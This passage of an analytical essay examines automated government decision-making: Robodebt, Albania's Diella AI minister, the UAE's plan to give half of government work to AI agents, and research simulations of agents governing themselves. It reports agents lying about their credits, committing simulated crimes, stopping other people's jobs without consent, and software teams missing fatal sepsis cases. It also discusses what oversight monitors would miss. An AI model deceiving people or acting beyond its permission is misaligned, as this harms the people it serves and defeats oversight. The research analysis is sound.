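Most of the checks inside the government failed, even though some of its own lawyers were right from the start. The departments could leave advice in draft, mislead the Ombudsman and settle with one claimant at a time. They couldn't avoid a court ruling that would apply to every averaged debt, or a commission that could compel them to hand over documents. Even the court depended on luck, since Murphy thought it unlikely that anyone could have brought the class action without a private law firm that agreed to be paid only if it won. Journalists and welfare groups made the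 false debts public in December 2016 but didn't stop the scheme. An unregulated state would have no such court or commission, and if a newspaper there reported false debts, nobody would have the power to cancel them.

AI agents might have avoided this particular mistake. The department averaged incomes because asking hundreds of thousands of employers for payslips would have taken too many staff, and agents could now do much of that work cheaply. They might also have noticed the conflict with the law, but people noticed it in 2014 and the cabinet proposal left out their warning. An agent ordered to find A$1.1 billion in savings could have left it out too, unless its makers had trained it to refuse. An agent's errors could also be harder to prove. Amato's lawyers could redo the government's sum, but a company that lost a contract through an AI system like the one Albania is introducing might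 have no calculation to check.

### Rules for the next automated decision

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that Australia consider a single legal framework for automation in government services. Under this framework, people would have a clear way to seek review, and agencies would explain their systems in plain language and make the rules and algorithms available to independent experts. The commission also proposed a body with the power to audit automated decisions. The government accepted 56 recommendations fully or in principle, according to iTnews' *Gov considers automated decision-making laws*.

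More than three years after the commission reported, the framework still doesn't exist. The Attorney-General's Department consulted the public from November 2024 to January 2025. In July 2026 the government announced that the Attorney-General would lead work on a framework, as Pollock (2026) reports in *Govt to develop framework regulating the use of ADM within federal agencies*. The independent MP Kate Chaney introduced her own bill in September, but her office's *Push for path to appeal computer determined health care* (2026) says the government is unlikely to support the bill while it works on its own safeguards.

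Officials who prepare new laws already have stricter guidance. The Office of Parliamentary Counsel's *Instructor Guidance Note—Automated decision making* (2026) tells them that a system needs express authority in legislation before it can make an administrative decision under that legislation, and warns that automation can produce many inaccurate decisions quickly. This addresses the legal flaw in Robodebt, but only if officials follow the guidance. In 2015 the officials had been told that they needed a new law and went ahead without one.

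Automation has spread to other services. An aged care assessment tool introduced in November 2025 had drawn 834 requests for internal review by the following July, according to iTnews' *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making*. The Senate had passed a bill to let human assessors override the tool, but the lower house had not yet done so.

Hamilton Locke's *Transparency in automated decision-making* describes a separate duty that takes effect on 10 December 2026. If organisations covered by the Privacy Act automate decisions that could significantly affect people, they will have to state in their privacy policies which kinds of decisions these are and what personal information they use. Such a notice would not have reached Amato, who didn't know anyone was assessing her, but it might have helped welfare groups and lawyers start asking about averaging before the first 20,000 letters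 went out.

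## Delegation under way in Albania and the United Arab Emirates

The program behind Robodebt applied one fixed rule to one kind of decision. Albania and the United Arab Emirates (UAE) plan to delegate far more to AI. Albania wants AI to help at every stage of public procurement, through which the state buys everything from ambulances to motorways. The UAE wants AI agents to take on half of its federal government's work. Neither plan has got far, so it is too early to tell how well the agents will do, but it is already clear who builds the systems and who is supposed to check them.

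### Albania's AI minister

Diella began in January 2025 as a chatbot that helped people obtain documents on e-Albania, the state's public services website. That September, Prime Minister Edi Rama presented it as a minister in charge of public procurement. He said it would be immune to bribes, intimidation and favouritism, and promised that tenders, in which firms bid for public contracts, would be "100 percent free from corruption", according to Tirana Times' *Albania Turns to Artificial Intelligence Amid Deep Corruption Crisis* (2025). Albania had good reason to want honest tenders, since several former ministers were in prison or on trial.

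Diella is not legally a minister. The constitution reserves that office for people eligible to sit in parliament, and the presidential decree appointing Rama's new government made him responsible for Diella. The software therefore has no vote in the cabinet and no authority of its own to sign contracts. The actor Anila Bisha sued the government, saying the avatar used her face and voice without permission. The government denies misusing her likeness.

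Diella seems to have had no part in choosing who won contracts during its first year as a minister. The government had still not fully explained how it would oversee tenders, according to IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (2026). The economy minister, Delina Ibrahimaj, hopes to bring AI into procurement by autumn 2027, according to the Media and Information Agency's government announcement *Inteligjenca artificiale në prokurimet publike*.

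Experts at the German Council on Foreign Relations wrote in December 2025 that Diella had made procurement decisions more efficient and impartial, Charter97 (2026) reports. That claim is hard to reconcile with the government's own timetable, and the same experts still called Albania's compliance with European procurement standards "problematic".

### The charges against the heads of the agency

The National Agency for the Information Society (AKSHI) built Diella and also runs e-Albania and other critical state systems. In December 2025, three months after Rama's promise, Albania's special anti-corruption prosecutors took action against eight people over AKSHI's own tenders. The agency's director and deputy director were placed under house arrest, according to Tirana Times' *AKSHI Director Arrested in Major Corruption Probe* (2025).

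Prosecutors allege that two businessmen led a criminal group that chose the winners of tenders in advance, inflated the value of contracts and used threats and violence to make rivals withdraw their complaints. Tirana Times' *Arrest Exposes Albania’s Crime-Politics Nexus* (2026) reports that the case covers 19 tenders with a combined ceiling of about 59 million euros. Some of the contracts were state secrets, which made it harder for outsiders to notice anything wrong.

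In August 2026, the Organized Crime and Corruption Reporting Project (OCCRP), a network of investigative journalists, published more details, which IntelliNews summarised. Prosecutors say officials took kickbacks, including cash hidden in wine boxes. They also suspect somebody kidnapped a technology entrepreneur and threatened to kill him unless he dropped his appeals against more than a dozen AKSHI tenders.

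No court has tried these accusations. In January 2026, Koha reported that prosecutors had not yet formally charged the two officials. By August they had charged both with breaking procurement rules and cooperating with a criminal organisation, but had not indicted anyone, the step that would send the case to trial. Both businessmen were under arrest by the end of that month, one in France. A court had approved the seizure of more than 40 million euros in assets, though an appeal court later overturned part of what the prosecutors had asked for.

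Gazeta Shqip's *Ish-drejtuesja e AKSHI-t, Mirlinda Karçanaj del pas 3 orësh nga SPAK!* reports that by October the former director had to report to the prosecutors twice a month. The investigation was still under way then, and it has also drawn attention to links between one of the businessmen and the former head of the intelligence service. Tirana Times' *Albania’s Former Spy Chief Faces New Corruption and Money Laundering Investigation* (2026) reports that the former intelligence chief is now under investigation for corruption and money laundering.

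OCCRP found that the work on Diella was not among the suspect tenders, so the case is no evidence that anyone tampered with the software, but it does involve the people who would have been best placed to do so. Rama argued correctly that software has no relatives or bank account, but the head of the agency that maintains it may have family and financial interests.

### A procurement system still to be built

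In November 2026, Rama told a peace forum in Paris that Albania aimed to conduct all public procurement through AI, according to 24 Orë's *Inteligjenca Artificiale do të jetë ndryshim loje* (2026). The same month, he presented a new procurement model in Albania. In its account of that event, *Modeli i ri i Prokurimit të Përqendruar*, the government's Media and Information Agency promises that technology will support every step while people make the decisions. Rama said that work on the new electronic system was only now ready to begin.

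Under the plan, a central purchasing body will buy for the ministries, with advice from the United Nations' procurement office. AI will analyse risks and draft the tender documents. Diella will open a virtual file on each firm, drawn from more than 40 public registers, so firms no longer have to collect certificates from different offices. It will also supervise the technical specifications, maximum price calculations and bid evaluations. A second assistant, Gjoni, will join it, according to 24 Orë's *Prokurimet publike me asistent të ri virtual* (2026).

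Rama's two statements are compatible if AI does all the work and an official signs at the end. How well that signature works as a check depends partly on how much time the official has, but also on whether he can safely disagree with a system meant to fight corruption. Suppose Diella ranks one ambulance maker first and the official honestly thinks the second-ranked maker builds better vehicles. If the prime minister has told the country that the software can't take bribes, an official who overrules it will look as if he has taken one, so approving the ranking is always safer for him. The government could reduce this pressure by making officials give reasons for approvals as well as refusals, and by having a second official score some tenders without seeing Diella's ranking.

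Rama cites figures to support his reforms. Contracts that the state negotiated directly, without competition, fell from 31 per cent of procedures in 2012 to 2.4 per cent last year. In 2025, 23 per cent of Albanian contracts had a single bidder, compared with 32.3 per cent in the European Union. SIGMA, a programme that assesses public administration in countries hoping to join the EU, gave Albanian procurement 81 points out of 100, the highest score in the region.

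If these figures are right, Albania has made real progress, but it did so before AI entered procurement. The figures would also miss some of the fraud that prosecutors allege at AKSHI. The prosecutors accuse three other businessmen of helping the group with false invoices and sham participation in tenders. A sham second bid improves the statistics because a contract with one real bidder is counted as having two.

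The virtual files are probably the most useful part of the plan. A firm that no longer has to visit ten offices meets fewer officials who could ask for a bribe, and fetching records from registers is easy to check. Diella could do this well without helping to decide who wins public tenders.

### The Emirates' two-year plan

Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum, the UAE's prime minister and the ruler of Dubai, announced a much larger programme on 23 April 2026. It aims to move 50 per cent of government sectors, services and operations to autonomous AI agents within two years, according to the Dubai Media Office, or by April 2028 if counted from the announcement.

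Later statements are vaguer about the deadline. The UAE Government's web page *Agentic AI for Government Services* gives it as 2028. In October, Omar Al Olama, the minister of state for AI, spoke of "the next two years", and the announcements in late November used the same phrase. If the two years started again each time, the deadline would already have slipped by seven months.

The Cabinet approved a full strategy in the last week of November. *UAE's next AI leap* (Gokulan, 2026) lists its main targets. The government aims to train 80,000 federal employees in AI and to cut the time it takes to complete operations and develop strategies by at least half. It also wants to improve the quality and accuracy of its work by 90 per cent, and to keep at least 90 per cent of its AI agents and models on secure government infrastructure.

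Some of these targets are hard to check. Suppose a government offers 400 services, and the 20 busiest receive 80 per cent of all applications. Agents could take over the 200 least used services, half of the total, and handle less than 11 per cent of applications. If they took over only the 20 busiest, they would handle 80 per cent of applications but just 5 per cent of services. The accuracy target is also unclear, because an office that gets 90 decisions in 100 right can't raise that by 90 per cent. The target presumably means cutting errors from ten to one in every 100 decisions, which nobody outside the government could confirm without error rates from before and after the change.

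The programme's work so far has mostly been preparation. In August more than 100 federal officials attended a workshop that a deputy minister called the operational start of using AI in strategy and policy (Webindia123, *UAE advances integration of agentic AI across Federal Government*, 2026). In September the prime minister unveiled an AI adviser to the Cabinet (Al Amir, *Mohammed bin Rashid unveils AI Cabinet adviser as new government season begins*, 2026). The government has also published a guide to designing services around agents. Mira, an assistant that will help the public use government services, is due in March 2027.

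The other main part is FedAI, a shared platform on which federal bodies can build and run agents without each setting up its own system. The government named its first 17 partners on 27 November. They include Microsoft, IBM, Oracle, Google Cloud and the local company Arabic.AI (Faisal, 2026, *UAE Enlists 17 AI Partners to Run Half Its Government*). None of this shows how many decisions agents already make.

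### Who can overrule an agent

The government's description of the agents has changed since the spring. In April, *UAE to deploy agentic AI across 50% of government* (Middle East AI News) reported that the agents would execute decisions "in real time without human intervention". An official review in May still referred to autonomous execution and decision-making. By August the workshop's guiding principle was "human leads, AI enables", and The Week (2026) reported that officials would remain responsible for setting priorities and making consequential judgments.

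This may be a real change of policy, but the workshop was about strategy and policymaking, where few governments would want an agent to act alone. Ordinary services could still run without a person. Much depends on which judgments count as consequential. Even a decision about a parking permit matters to a disabled driver who can't get to work without one. Officials may not have decided which judgments count yet, since the workshop also covered how to classify tasks.

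Al Olama describes a federal "control tower" that records what the agents do and how they reach their decisions. AI systems and employees continuously audit these records, according to *عمر العلماء* (Khalil [خليل], 2026). In the same discussion, Al Olama called for rules to stop autonomous systems from deciding to kill people or launch weapons. The control tower should be good at detecting an agent that departs from its instructions, but it could easily miss a faulty instruction like Robodebt's averaging rule.

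The UAE Government's *The UAE Charter for the Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* also calls for human oversight to correct errors and biases. The charter is a statement of principles, though, and a resident who receives a wrong decision needs to know which official to contact. Computer Weekly's *UAE's push towards agentic AI raises stakes for governance and accountability* quotes an expert who wants every system to have one named owner accountable for its performance, and wants people to be able to challenge its decisions.

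People in the UAE can ask a court to annul an administrative decision, usually within 60 days, so an opinion article in the Taipei Times (2026) goes too far, at least for the UAE, in warning that government by AI agents would leave citizens with "no recourse". But a lawsuit is slow and expensive. About nine in ten residents are foreigners, and many may not want to sue the state that renews their visas. Experts at a roundtable held by ORF Middle East, a think tank, recommended access to a human decision-maker, an appeals procedure and the ability to reverse decisions, but residents cannot yet rely on these as rights against an agent.

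The case for faster licensing is strong, and a quick appeal to a person makes it stronger. Suppose a restaurant owner pays 1,000 dirhams a day in rent while waiting for a licence, and an AI agent cuts the wait from 20 days to 10. The owner saves 10,000 dirhams. Suppose also that the agent wrongly refuses one application in 100, and that a refused owner loses 200,000 dirhams because the restaurant never opens. The average loss is 2,000 dirhams per applicant, so applicants still gain 8,000 each on average, but one owner in 100 is ruined. If that owner could get a person to correct the mistake within ten days, the loss would be about 10,000 dirhams, and the average loss per applicant would fall to 100.

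Voters can't provide this protection in the UAE, because the rulers choose the Cabinet and the partly elected national assembly only gives advice. The state also gets some of its revenue from oil, so taxpayers have less influence than they do elsewhere. Residents have some leverage, since the economy depends on foreign companies and workers who can leave. An investment bank that lost its best staff to visa errors would complain, and ministers would probably listen. A construction worker who had borrowed money to pay a recruiter would find it much harder to leave or to be heard.

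### Capture through whoever builds the system

The alleged scheme at AKSHI shows which parts of corruption software could make harder and which it would leave alone:

| Step in a tender | What prosecutors allege | What AI could improve | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setting the maximum price | Officials inflated it | Comparison with past prices | Someone changes the price data |
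| Choosing the winner | The group decided in advance | The same scoring for every bid | Someone changes the scoring |
| Hearing complaints | The group threatened rivals | Faster replies | Threats work as before |

The scoring would be the most tempting target for manipulation. Suppose the health ministry scores bidders out of 100 on price and out of 100 on delivery record. One firm gets 90 for price and 60 for delivery, and its rival gets 70 and 95. If price counts for 60 per cent of the total, the rival wins by 80 points to 78. At 65 per cent, the first firm wins by 79.5 to 78.75.

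Both weightings are reasonable, so an auditor who looked only at this tender would find nothing suspicious. A corrupt official could already pick the weighting that favoured a friend, but only for the tenders he handled. Someone who could adjust the central system might skew hundreds of tenders at once, because the software would apply the new weighting to all of them in the same way.

The Albanian government has said that Diella's decisions will be auditable. This would be an improvement over paper files if the auditors didn't depend on AKSHI. The system should publish its weighting before any bids arrive, and an outside body should record who changes it and when. Losing firms could then redo the calculation themselves.

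None of this would have protected the entrepreneur whom prosecutors believe the group kidnapped. Criminals who can't threaten Diella can still threaten a bidder, and fair scoring doesn't help a firm that has withdrawn its bid or its appeal. Albania's best protection here was a prosecutor's office that could investigate AKSHI, arrest people and ask a court to seize their property. Those prosecutors will have to remain independent when the evidence is stored on computers that AKSHI runs.

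The UAE has no comparable case against the builders of its programme, but some of its suppliers will also help to teach officials how to use agents. Microsoft, Google Cloud and Oracle are FedAI partners and are among the nine companies that will help to train federal employees, according to *UAE enlists nine technology companies to accelerate government-wide adoption of Agentic AI* (Ata, 2026). The training may be very good, because these companies know their products better than anyone. But they sell agents or computing, so they have little reason to explain when a ministry would be better off without an agent.

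Capture could also happen without a bribe or a plan. A ministry might ask an agent to write the specification for its next computing contract. If the agent learned mostly from one company's manuals, it might specify features that only that company offers, and the company would win contract after contract. Having 17 partners reduces this danger if ministries can easily move their agents from one supplier to another. Otherwise, each ministry will in practice have one supplier.

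### Many ministries on one platform

Albania has already had a shared platform fail. In May 2022 the government closed most of its service counters and moved applications to e-Albania. Two months later a cyberattack, which Albania and the United States blamed on Iran, forced the government to take the site offline, leaving people who needed a document with no counter to go to. Rama now says that 95 per cent of services are online, according to 24 Orë's *Rama* (2026).

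FedAI would put many of the UAE's federal bodies in a similar position. A shared platform is cheaper, and one well-staffed security team can protect it better than dozens of small teams can protect separate systems. Suppose 40 bodies run separate systems, each with a 5 per cent chance a year of a fault that stops its work for a day. The country should expect two stoppages a year, almost always on different days. If all 40 instead share one platform with a 1 per cent chance of such a fault, the expected number of bodies stopped each year falls from 2 to 0.4, but a platform fault stops all 40 at once.

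With these numbers, the shared platform is the better choice unless 40 offices stopping on the same day would do more than five times as much harm as 40 offices stopping on different days. The harm probably wouldn't be that much greater for licences and certificates, but it may well be for customs, border control, payments and emergency services, because these rely on one another to cope with a crisis.

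A mistake shared across ministries may be harder to find than a stoppage, which is obvious. FedAI is meant to let ministries share the solutions they develop, so if one ministry builds an agent that misreads a common type of foreign document, others may copy the agent and its mistake. The auditors in the control tower might also overlook the mistake if they run on the same model.

The range of partners could help, since FedAI is supposed to offer a choice of models and tools. The government could require the auditing systems to use a different model from the agents they check. It could also install each update in two of the 40 bodies and wait a week before giving it to the rest. A fault that appeared within the week would then affect two bodies instead of 40. The delay would be short, but a government that has promised to finish in two years has a reason to skip it.

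### Models that another country can withdraw

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). The models returned on 1 July. OpenAI also limited the initial release of its GPT-5.6 model that year at the US government's request. A ministry in Albania or the UAE that had built its services on one of the withdrawn models would have lost access to it, even though both countries are on good terms with Washington and neither step was meant to punish them.

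Both countries rely on American technology. ODINT (2026), a website that analyses publicly available information, reports that AKSHI developed Diella with Microsoft's cloud service and OpenAI's models. The website is not an official source, but its report is plausible because a small country would have few alternatives to a foreign model. The UAE is less dependent because it has trained its own language models, including the Falcon series, and local companies such as Presight and ai71 are helping to train its staff. But several of FedAI's largest partners are American, and Abu Dhabi, the largest emirate, has a separate government project with OpenAI.

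How exposed a ministry is depends on where its model runs:

| Arrangement | What a foreign government could cut off | When the ministry would notice |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign model on the supplier's computers | The model itself | The same day |
| Foreign model on the ministry's computers | Updates, repairs and the licence | After weeks or months |
| The country's own model on its own computers | New chips and spare parts | After a year or more |

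The UAE aims to keep 90 per cent of its agents and models on secure government infrastructure, which would move most of them out of the top row and protect private data as well as continuity. Up to 10 per cent would remain outside, and these could include the most capable models, which companies are least willing to let customers run themselves. Even the arrangement in the bottom row falls short of full independence, because the best AI chips are American designs that the UAE can buy only with American permission.

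Suppose agents decide 5,000 visa applications a day, and the remaining staff can decide 1,000. If the model is unavailable for 19 days, 76,000 applications pile up. When it is available again, the ministry can rent twice the usual computing power and clear the backlog in about 15 days, which no human office could do. A gap like the one in June would therefore be a nuisance for most applicants. If the model were unavailable for a year, the backlog would reach 1.46 million, and the ministry would have to switch to another model or rehire people.

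A second model ready for use would shorten the gap only if the ministry had already tested it on real cases, because an agent's instructions, tools and safeguards may work differently with another model. Every day, the ministry could also send one application in 20 to the second model and compare the results. This would raise its computing costs slightly but reveal some of the mistakes that copies of a single model share.

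Staff are the other reserve. The UAE plans to train its 80,000 employees to work with agents, which suggests that it expects to keep many of them for now. But people forget how to do work they no longer do. An official who has spent five years only approving an agent's visa decisions may not be able to decide 50 cases a day alone, and a government under pressure to save money may not replace him when he retires. Regular days of working without AI would preserve some of the skill, much as airline pilots practise flying by hand to keep theirs.

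A foreign supplier's power to withdraw a model also affects how long an AGI-controlled state could last. If another government could switch off the state's AI systems, the state would not be wholly unregulated. That power would weaken a dictator who ruled through AI, but it would give his citizens little protection, because the other government would act in its own interest and might prefer an obedient dictator. To remove this last outside check, a ruler would need his own models, chips and power stations, which very few countries could build today.

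## Experiments in which AI agents govern themselves

The AI systems in Albania and the UAE still work under ministers, courts and foreign suppliers, so they show little about how agents would behave if they made the rules themselves. Researchers have begun to study this in simulations in which a few AI agents share a town or a fishery, pass laws and live under them. A researcher can run a simulation many times and change one rule each time, which no government would do with its own population.

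### Five towns with the same rules

*Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026) ran five simulated towns for 15 days, each with ten AI agents. The towns differed only in the language models behind the agents. Each had the same town hall, library and police station, the same live news and New York weather, and the same ten jobs, from engineer to conflict mediator. Agents had to keep earning energy and died if they ran out. At the town hall they could propose new rules, share out common resources or vote to remove one another, and a proposal needed 70 per cent of the votes to pass. The rules banned theft, violence, arson, deception and hoarding.

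| Model | Crimes | Agents alive at the end | Politics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0 | 10 | 58 proposals, 98% yes votes |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 683 | 10 | Moderate activity, real disagreement |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 183 | 0, after about four days | A few proposals before the collapse |
| GPT-5-mini | 2 | 0, within seven days | No votes at all |
| All four mixed | 352 | 3 | Most votes, least agreement |

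Gemini's agents robbed, punched and set fires throughout the 15 days, yet all of them survived. GPT-5-mini's agents were peaceful but neglected the actions they needed to survive.

In the peaceful Claude town, only about seven of the 332 votes were against a proposal. Akkil and colleagues treat approval above 85 per cent as a sign of rubber-stamping. Ten copies of one model, like the five voting copies, may agree simply because they reason alike.

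The Claude town also had the most confirmed lies. In 18 cases, an agent asked others for credits and claimed to have none left when the town's accounts showed that it had some. Deception was against the rules, but the crime count covered only punches, thefts and arson. A government that monitored its agents only for those crimes would have found none in this town.

### Claude agents in mixed company

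The Claude agents committed crimes only in the mixed town. *Emergence World*, a shorter account by Emergence AI, the company that ran the experiment, concludes that a safe agent can learn unsafe habits from its neighbours. The evidence for this is thin. The paper's breakdown by agent lists 237 crimes in the mixed town, fewer than the 352 the company reports. Two Gemini agents committed 216 of the 237, while one of the two Claude agents committed three and the other none.

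The pair committed three crimes in 8,168 actions, which is a very low rate but still higher than in the Claude town, where the ten agents committed none. If those ten were as active as the pair, they would have committed about 15 crimes at the same rate. Being in the mixed town therefore probably made some difference to the pair, although one agent in one run might have committed all three crimes in a single quarrel. The mixed town had a larger and opposite effect on Grok's agents. Crimes made up 4.6 per cent of their actions in their own town and 0.4 per cent in the mixed one.

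If a government buys models from several suppliers, as the UAE plans to do, and tests each one only on its own, it won't know how they will behave together.

### Small models and a menu of crimes

The figures come from one representative run of each town. Emergence AI ran each version several times and reports that the numbers varied but the broad pattern held. It chose cheap, fast versions of Grok, Gemini and GPT because running ten agents for 15 days takes a lot of computing. Claude Sonnet is a mid-range Anthropic model, so its advantage may be partly due to greater ability rather than better conduct. None of the towns used a company's strongest model, and the leading models of late 2026 are much more capable than all four.

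The agents also chose their actions from a list of more than 120 tools, which included punching, stealing and arson. It makes some sense to include arson, since people in a real town can commit it, but a model may treat a listed tool as something it is supposed to try, even with a warning attached. The designers could have prevented every fire by removing the arson tool, while a real government can't remove people's ability to set fires.

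*Researchers let AI models run a simulated society* (Angelo, 2026) describes Emergence AI as an enterprise AI startup. The company ends its account by calling for "formally verified safety architectures", meaning safety systems mathematically proven to work as specified. That may be good advice, but an enterprise AI company has a commercial interest in that conclusion. Emergence AI has released its prompts and logs, so others can check the counts.

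### A fishery whose users write the law

A simpler experiment makes it easier to see why a community survives or fails. In GovSim, a simulation from 2024, agents share a lake and must avoid overfishing it. *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (Rehm, 2026) introduces GovSim-SelfGovern, a version in which the agents also write the laws.

Five agents fish for up to 12 rounds. After each round the remaining fish double, up to the most the lake can hold:

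next stock = min(*C*, 2 × (*S* − *H*))

Here *S* is the stock before fishing, *H* is the total catch and *C* is the lake's capacity in the next round. With a capacity of 100, the group can catch 50 every round, because the 50 fish left double to 100. If it tries to catch 60 every round, the stock falls from 100 to 80, then to 40, and the third catch empties the lake. Each agent needs 7 units a round, so the group needs 35. An agent that falls short uses its savings, and if they run out, it starves and leaves the game.

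After fishing, the agents talk, and each may propose a law as a short computer program. A law can limit catches, fine offenders, move resources between agents and a common treasury, or expel a member. A checking program first runs each proposal on a copy of the community and rejects it if, for example, it creates resources from nothing. The agent that proposed it gets two chances to fix it. The other agents then see a one-sentence summary of the proposal and a list of its immediate effects, and vote. A law that wins a majority runs automatically every round until the agents repeal it.

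Rehm tested eight models from four companies, with five runs each, at three levels of scarcity. His main measure was intact survival, which requires that the community last all 12 rounds and nobody starve. An expelled agent doesn't count as starved, so a community can be "intact" with fewer than five members.

| Setting | Lake's capacity | Sustainable catch per round | Intact survival without self-rule | Intact survival with self-rule |
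|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plenty | 100 | 50 | 52.5% | 75.0% |
| Duress | Falls to 65 | 32.5 | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| Fatal scarcity | Falls to 56 | 28 | 0% | 2.5% |

Self-rule seems to help when resources are plentiful, but the result could be luck. In 15 of Rehm's 40 matched pairs of runs, only one of the two communities survived intact, and in 12 of those 15 it was the one with self-rule. If self-rule made no difference, a split at least that uneven would occur 3.5 per cent of the time. But Rehm made six comparisons of this kind, which makes a chance result more likely, and the standard correction raises the figure to 21 per cent. The results also varied by model. With self-rule, the number of intact communities rose from none to four out of five for Claude Haiku 4.5 but fell from three to one for Mistral Small 4.

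Under duress, the group can survive only by saving in the early rounds, when fish are still plentiful. Under fatal scarcity, saving isn't enough, because catching half the lake's capacity every round would bring in about 380 units over the whole game, and five agents need 420.

Rehm then changed one condition at a time under fatal scarcity. When the treasury started with 100 units, more than enough to cover the gap, intact survival rose from 2.5 to 27.5 per cent. The agents still had to pass a law to share the money out, and only three of the eight models did so. Letting the models reason at length before proposing and voting also raised intact survival to 27.5 per cent, but all 11 successful communities had expelled someone, whereas ten of the 11 that succeeded with the reserve kept all five members.

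Giving one agent the power to pass laws alone raised intact survival to only 15.0 per cent, an increase that could be due to chance. All six successes came from two models. The dictators also passed slightly fewer laws than the majorities did, so the experiment can't separate the effect of one-agent rule from the effect of passing fewer laws. But it doesn't support the idea that a community in crisis only needs someone who can decide without a vote.

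### Votes on a law that removes a member

A catch of 28 units feeds four agents, so expelling one member early could have saved the rest. The agents often proposed expulsions, but proposals that named the agents to be expelled passed only 1.6 per cent of the time, compared with 35 per cent for catch limits. Many of these proposals would have expelled far more agents than necessary. Under fatal scarcity, 91 of the 118 that named agents would have expelled at least two at once, often including the proposer, and only one of the 91 passed.

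Rehm noticed that expulsions passed more often when they did not take effect immediately. He tested this by changing the condition that triggered the removal in one real law. In one version the removal happened at once, so the list of effects on the ballot named the agent who would be removed. In the other it would happen in a later round, so the list showed nothing. The law received 8 per cent approval in the first version and 55 per cent in the second.

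Two thirds of the voters' written explanations for the delayed version mentioned the removal, so they had not simply overlooked it. Showing them the full program lowered approval of both versions, but the gap remained. A follow-up tested timing and naming separately. Approval was 15 per cent when the removal was immediate and voters were told only the number of victims, so the delay mattered more than leaving out the name. Naming the victim of a delayed removal lowered approval by 39 percentage points when the victim was the voter, and by less than 6 when it was someone else.

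One added sentence could have an even larger effect. Under fatal scarcity, 91 per cent of agents accepted their own removal when the sentence was about duty to the community, compared with 2.5 per cent when it was about self-interest. Whoever writes the agents' instructions or designs the ballot could therefore decide the outcome without altering the vote count.

Human legislators also find it easier to vote for painful measures that take effect later. In 1983 the US Congress voted to raise the age for a full state pension from 65 to 67, but the first increase came about twenty years later. Future pensioners had those years to object and elect someone else. If a parliament of agents voted to cut off a region's hospitals whenever the budget fell below some level, people there might learn of it only when the law took effect.

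### Teams in which nobody checks the whole

The agents in the fishery had reasons to disagree, since each needed to eat. Agents that share a goal can fail for another reason. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams of nine copies of the same model, one manager and eight programmers, at writing software that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis.

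No software could meet both requirements in the instructions, which were to catch at least 95 per cent of sepsis cases and to keep the average cost below $1,000 per patient. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so the software had to treat at least 27 of them. Even if it treated only those 27 and discharged everyone else, the average cost would be $1,445.

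With Mythos Preview, the strongest of the five Claude models in the study, the team's software had a sepsis detection rate 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's. It missed 16 or 17 more patients out of 28, and every missed case was fatal according to the task description. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and no more than 5 for the two weakest. But in another task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points. More capable models were not reliably better or worse in teams, and a good result on one task did not predict a good result on another.

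Srinivasan and colleagues trace much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem to the others. The manager divided the work into eight parts, and each programmer finished its own. Teams tested the complete program less often, noticed missed patients less often and were less likely to fix the problem when they did notice. These three differences statistically account for 84 per cent of the gap. The same behaviour appeared in the news task but explained much less of the gap there.

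Having the agents review each other's work did not reliably help. The best remedy was to make one agent responsible for the safety of the whole system, let it change any part, and have the manager write down the safety requirements first. In most cases this brought the team back to roughly the single agent's level.

The study used only Claude models, which limits how far its results generalize. It also treats the single agent's choice as the right one, although a team that missed more patients was keeping closer to the budget, as it had also been instructed to do. Still, a ministry's agents could fail in the same way if each did its part of an ambulance purchase correctly but none checked whether the vehicles would last.

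An unregulated state could appoint one of its own agents as safety lead, so it would not need an outside body to correct this weakness. But if the lead ran on the same model as the other agents, it might share their blind spots, as the AI chief executive in Project Vend did.

### One agent for everyone or one each

*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) studied agents that serve different people. It used newer models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6, in 77 scenarios where people's requests compete for something scarce, such as computing time, clinic appointments or places in a shared booking. Either one agent served everybody, or each person had their own agent and the agents could message each other.

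The single shared agent did better overall in all four settings. When researchers shared a computing budget too small for all their jobs, one Opus 5 agent achieved 64 per cent of the best possible result, compared with 30 per cent for separate Opus 5 agents. When groups ordered food or booked trips, the shared agent honoured one person's particular request about twice as often as separate agents did. In urgent clinic bookings, Opus 5 succeeded 84 per cent of the time with a shared agent and about 70 per cent with separate ones.

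Agents were more passive in larger groups. When four people shared the computing budget, 66 per cent of Claude Sonnet 5's agents acted at least once, but with 16 people only 10 per cent did. Agents based on GPT and Qwen models often stopped or shrank other people's jobs without asking. Groups where this happened usually scored higher, because the score measured total value, not whether the people who lost out had agreed to it.

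These results support the worry that citizens' personal AI advisers would coordinate less well than one ministry, which would give governments a respectable reason to centralise. But the shared agent in these tests had no interests of its own and had full information about what everyone wanted. A central system that served a president or a supplier might be just as efficient while ignoring everyone else's interests.

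The disadvantage of separate agents was also fairly easy to reduce. In the clinic, clearer instructions raised the separate Opus 5 agents' success rate to 95 per cent, above the shared agent's. When Paliskara and colleagues reran failed group bookings, simply trying again succeeded in 46 per cent of Opus 5's cases, while adding software that made an agent read its messages before paying succeeded in 73 per cent. But each remedy worked in its own setting, and somebody with authority over all the agents had to introduce it.

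### From a simulated town to a state

The rules of a simulation can matter as much as the models in it. In *Artificial Institutions* (Chupilkin, 2026), the same AI buyers and sellers traded under five sets of market rules. They achieved 88.6 per cent of the possible gains from trade when a central system collected and matched sealed bids, but 56.4 per cent when they met in random pairs and each made one offer. Gemini's agents achieved 100 per cent under the sealed-bid rules and 35 per cent in a market where offers arrived one at a time. Chupilkin warns against treating such results as stable facts about models or people. By the same reasoning, Gemini 3 Flash's 683 crimes reflect the town's tools and penalties as well as the model, and a different penal code might have produced a different number.

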